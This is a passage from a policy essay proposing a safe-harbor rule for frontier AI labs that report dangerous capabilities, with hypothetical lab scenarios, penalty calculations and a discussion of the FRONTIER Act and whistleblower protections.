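Employees can reveal dangers that evaluators never think to ask about. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. It doesn't include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients, so it may offer little help to researchers in the position that OpenAI's three dismissed employees describe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower protections. The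 FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but omits those protections, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. The new bill would let an employee send the government a confidential report, but it would not stop the lab from firing that employee.

### A model rule and three labs

A short rule that combines these choices could read as follows.

1. A lab tests every frontier model, including those only its staff use, by methods at least as strong as a published minimum, and logs every run.
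2. Each quarter, the lab sends its logs and results to an independent reporting office. It reports within 72 hours if a model reaches a capability threshold or the lab cannot rule that out.
3. Nobody may use a timely report to sue, fine or prosecute the lab, or to exclude its other products. People may still sue over actual harm, using other evidence.
4. If a reported model endangers the public, the lab gets 14 days to fix the problem. The government may then restrict particular uses, and after that suspend the model for 45 days at a time. It may skip steps only if it finds in writing that the danger is imminent, and the lab may challenge that finding at once.
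5. The government pays half the sales a lab loses in the first suspension of a model it reported on time.
6. A lab that withholds a result or skips a required test loses these protections and owes one day's sales for each day of delay.
7. Independent evaluators may inspect the logs and require further tests. A lab may not punish anyone for giving information to the reporting office.

Suppose three hypothetical labs have the same model and $40 billion each in annual sales. One runs the virology quiz properly, the model scores 66, and the lab reports within 72 hours that it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The reporting office brings in government biologists, and the lab spends the next two weeks building a classifier to block dangerous answers. If the classifier works, the lab keeps selling the model. If it doesn't, a 45-day suspension costs the lab about $2.5 billion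 after compensation.

At a rival lab, managers allow one attempt per question and report a score of 48. The log records one attempt where the minimum is ten, so the office can identify the violation without knowing that a better test would have produced a 66. The penalty exceeds the most a lab could save through weak testing, $0.8 billion in the earlier calculation, in just over a week. If the managers ran exactly ten attempts, they would comply, and only an evaluator who asked for more attempts could expose the gap between the reported score and what fuller testing would produce.

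Executives at the last lab see the 66, delete the run and report the 48. The false log looks normal, so the office learns the truth only if an evaluator finds traces of the missing run or an employee comes forward. Suppose an engineer comes forward after six months. The lab owes $20 billion and gets no compensation if the government suspends the model. Even with a 30% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $6 billion, more than twice the reporting lab's worst-case loss from the 45-day suspension.

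### Could it excuse recklessness?

A lab might train a dangerous model carelessly, report it on time and collect compensation. This worry is reasonable, because sweeping immunity for polluters appeared to increase pollution. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, to back up a developer's other duties.

The model rule protects the report, but the lab is still liable for harm. If someone used the lab's AI model to start an epidemic, victims could still sue and demand the original test logs, which the lab had to keep anyway. A lawmaker could reduce the remaining temptation to abuse the rule by copying aviation's exclusions for deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Under those exclusions, a lab would get no compensation if it ignored its own safety framework or repeatedly reported crossing capability thresholds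 without improving its safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act's liability shield for verifiers is harder to defend. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless a victim proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might attract firms to a risky new business, but it would also protect careless verifiers. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that follow best practices.

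### What happens in a real emergency

No responsible government would wait 14 days if it believed an AI model was about to help someone release a pathogen. The model rule lets officials act at once, provided they explain why in writing and defend the decision quickly. They give up the power to act without giving reasons or without a time limit, which they shouldn't need to stop an attack.

This exception leaves the least protection for the most alarming reports. Suppose a model is so dangerous that the government would bar the lab from its markets no matter how it learned of the danger, costing the lab $100 billion. Reporting the model makes that loss certain. If hiding it carried a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty on top of that loss would have to be about $233 billion for the expected cost of hiding to equal the cost of reporting. If evaluators and employees raised the chance of discovery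 to 95%, a penalty of about $5.3 billion would be enough. A safe harbor can make labs more candid about moderate dangers, but for extreme ones the government has to rely mainly on independent detection.

### Promises that only a statute could make credible

A Commerce Secretary could announce a ladder, and the next Secretary could withdraw it. For example, the Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. In January 2025 a departmental memo was enough to dissolve the review board in the middle of an investigation, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts. The transportation board, which Congress established by law, has lasted for about sixty years.

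The FAA's promise to pilots has lasted since the 1970s, even though it rests on the agency's own regulations and policy. Pilots can trust it because the agency has kept it many thousands of times and would lose a valuable source of information if it stopped. Labs have no such record to rely on, and a lab could lose most of its business if the government broke its promise once.

| Promise to a lab | What officials can do alone | What a statute would add |
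|---|---|---|
| Time to fix a problem | Announce a policy that a successor can drop | A right the lab can enforce in court |
| A separate recipient | Arrange one between agencies | Secure funding, and protection from closure by memo |
| No use of the report in private lawsuits | Resist handing over the government's copy | A ban on using any copy as evidence |
| No action by other agencies outside the ladder | Obtain a presidential order, which the president can revoke | A single legal route for restricting a model |
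| Compensation | Very little without money from Congress | A formula and the money to pay it |
| Safety for whistleblowers | Keep their names confidential | A right to sue an employer that retaliates |

A statute can also lapse, as the 2015 cybersecurity law has repeatedly, but that law's protections still cover information that companies shared before it expired. An AI safe harbor should likewise keep protecting reports made while it was in force, so that a lab deciding whether to report this year doesn't have to predict what Congress will do next year.

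The safe harbor's wording also has to cover every power officials could use to restrict a reported model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence users would obtain Anthropic's models. Unless the safe harbor also limited export controls and procurement exclusions, officials could use those powers to suspend a reported model and bypass the hearing and the time limits. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, and both it and Moran's bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.
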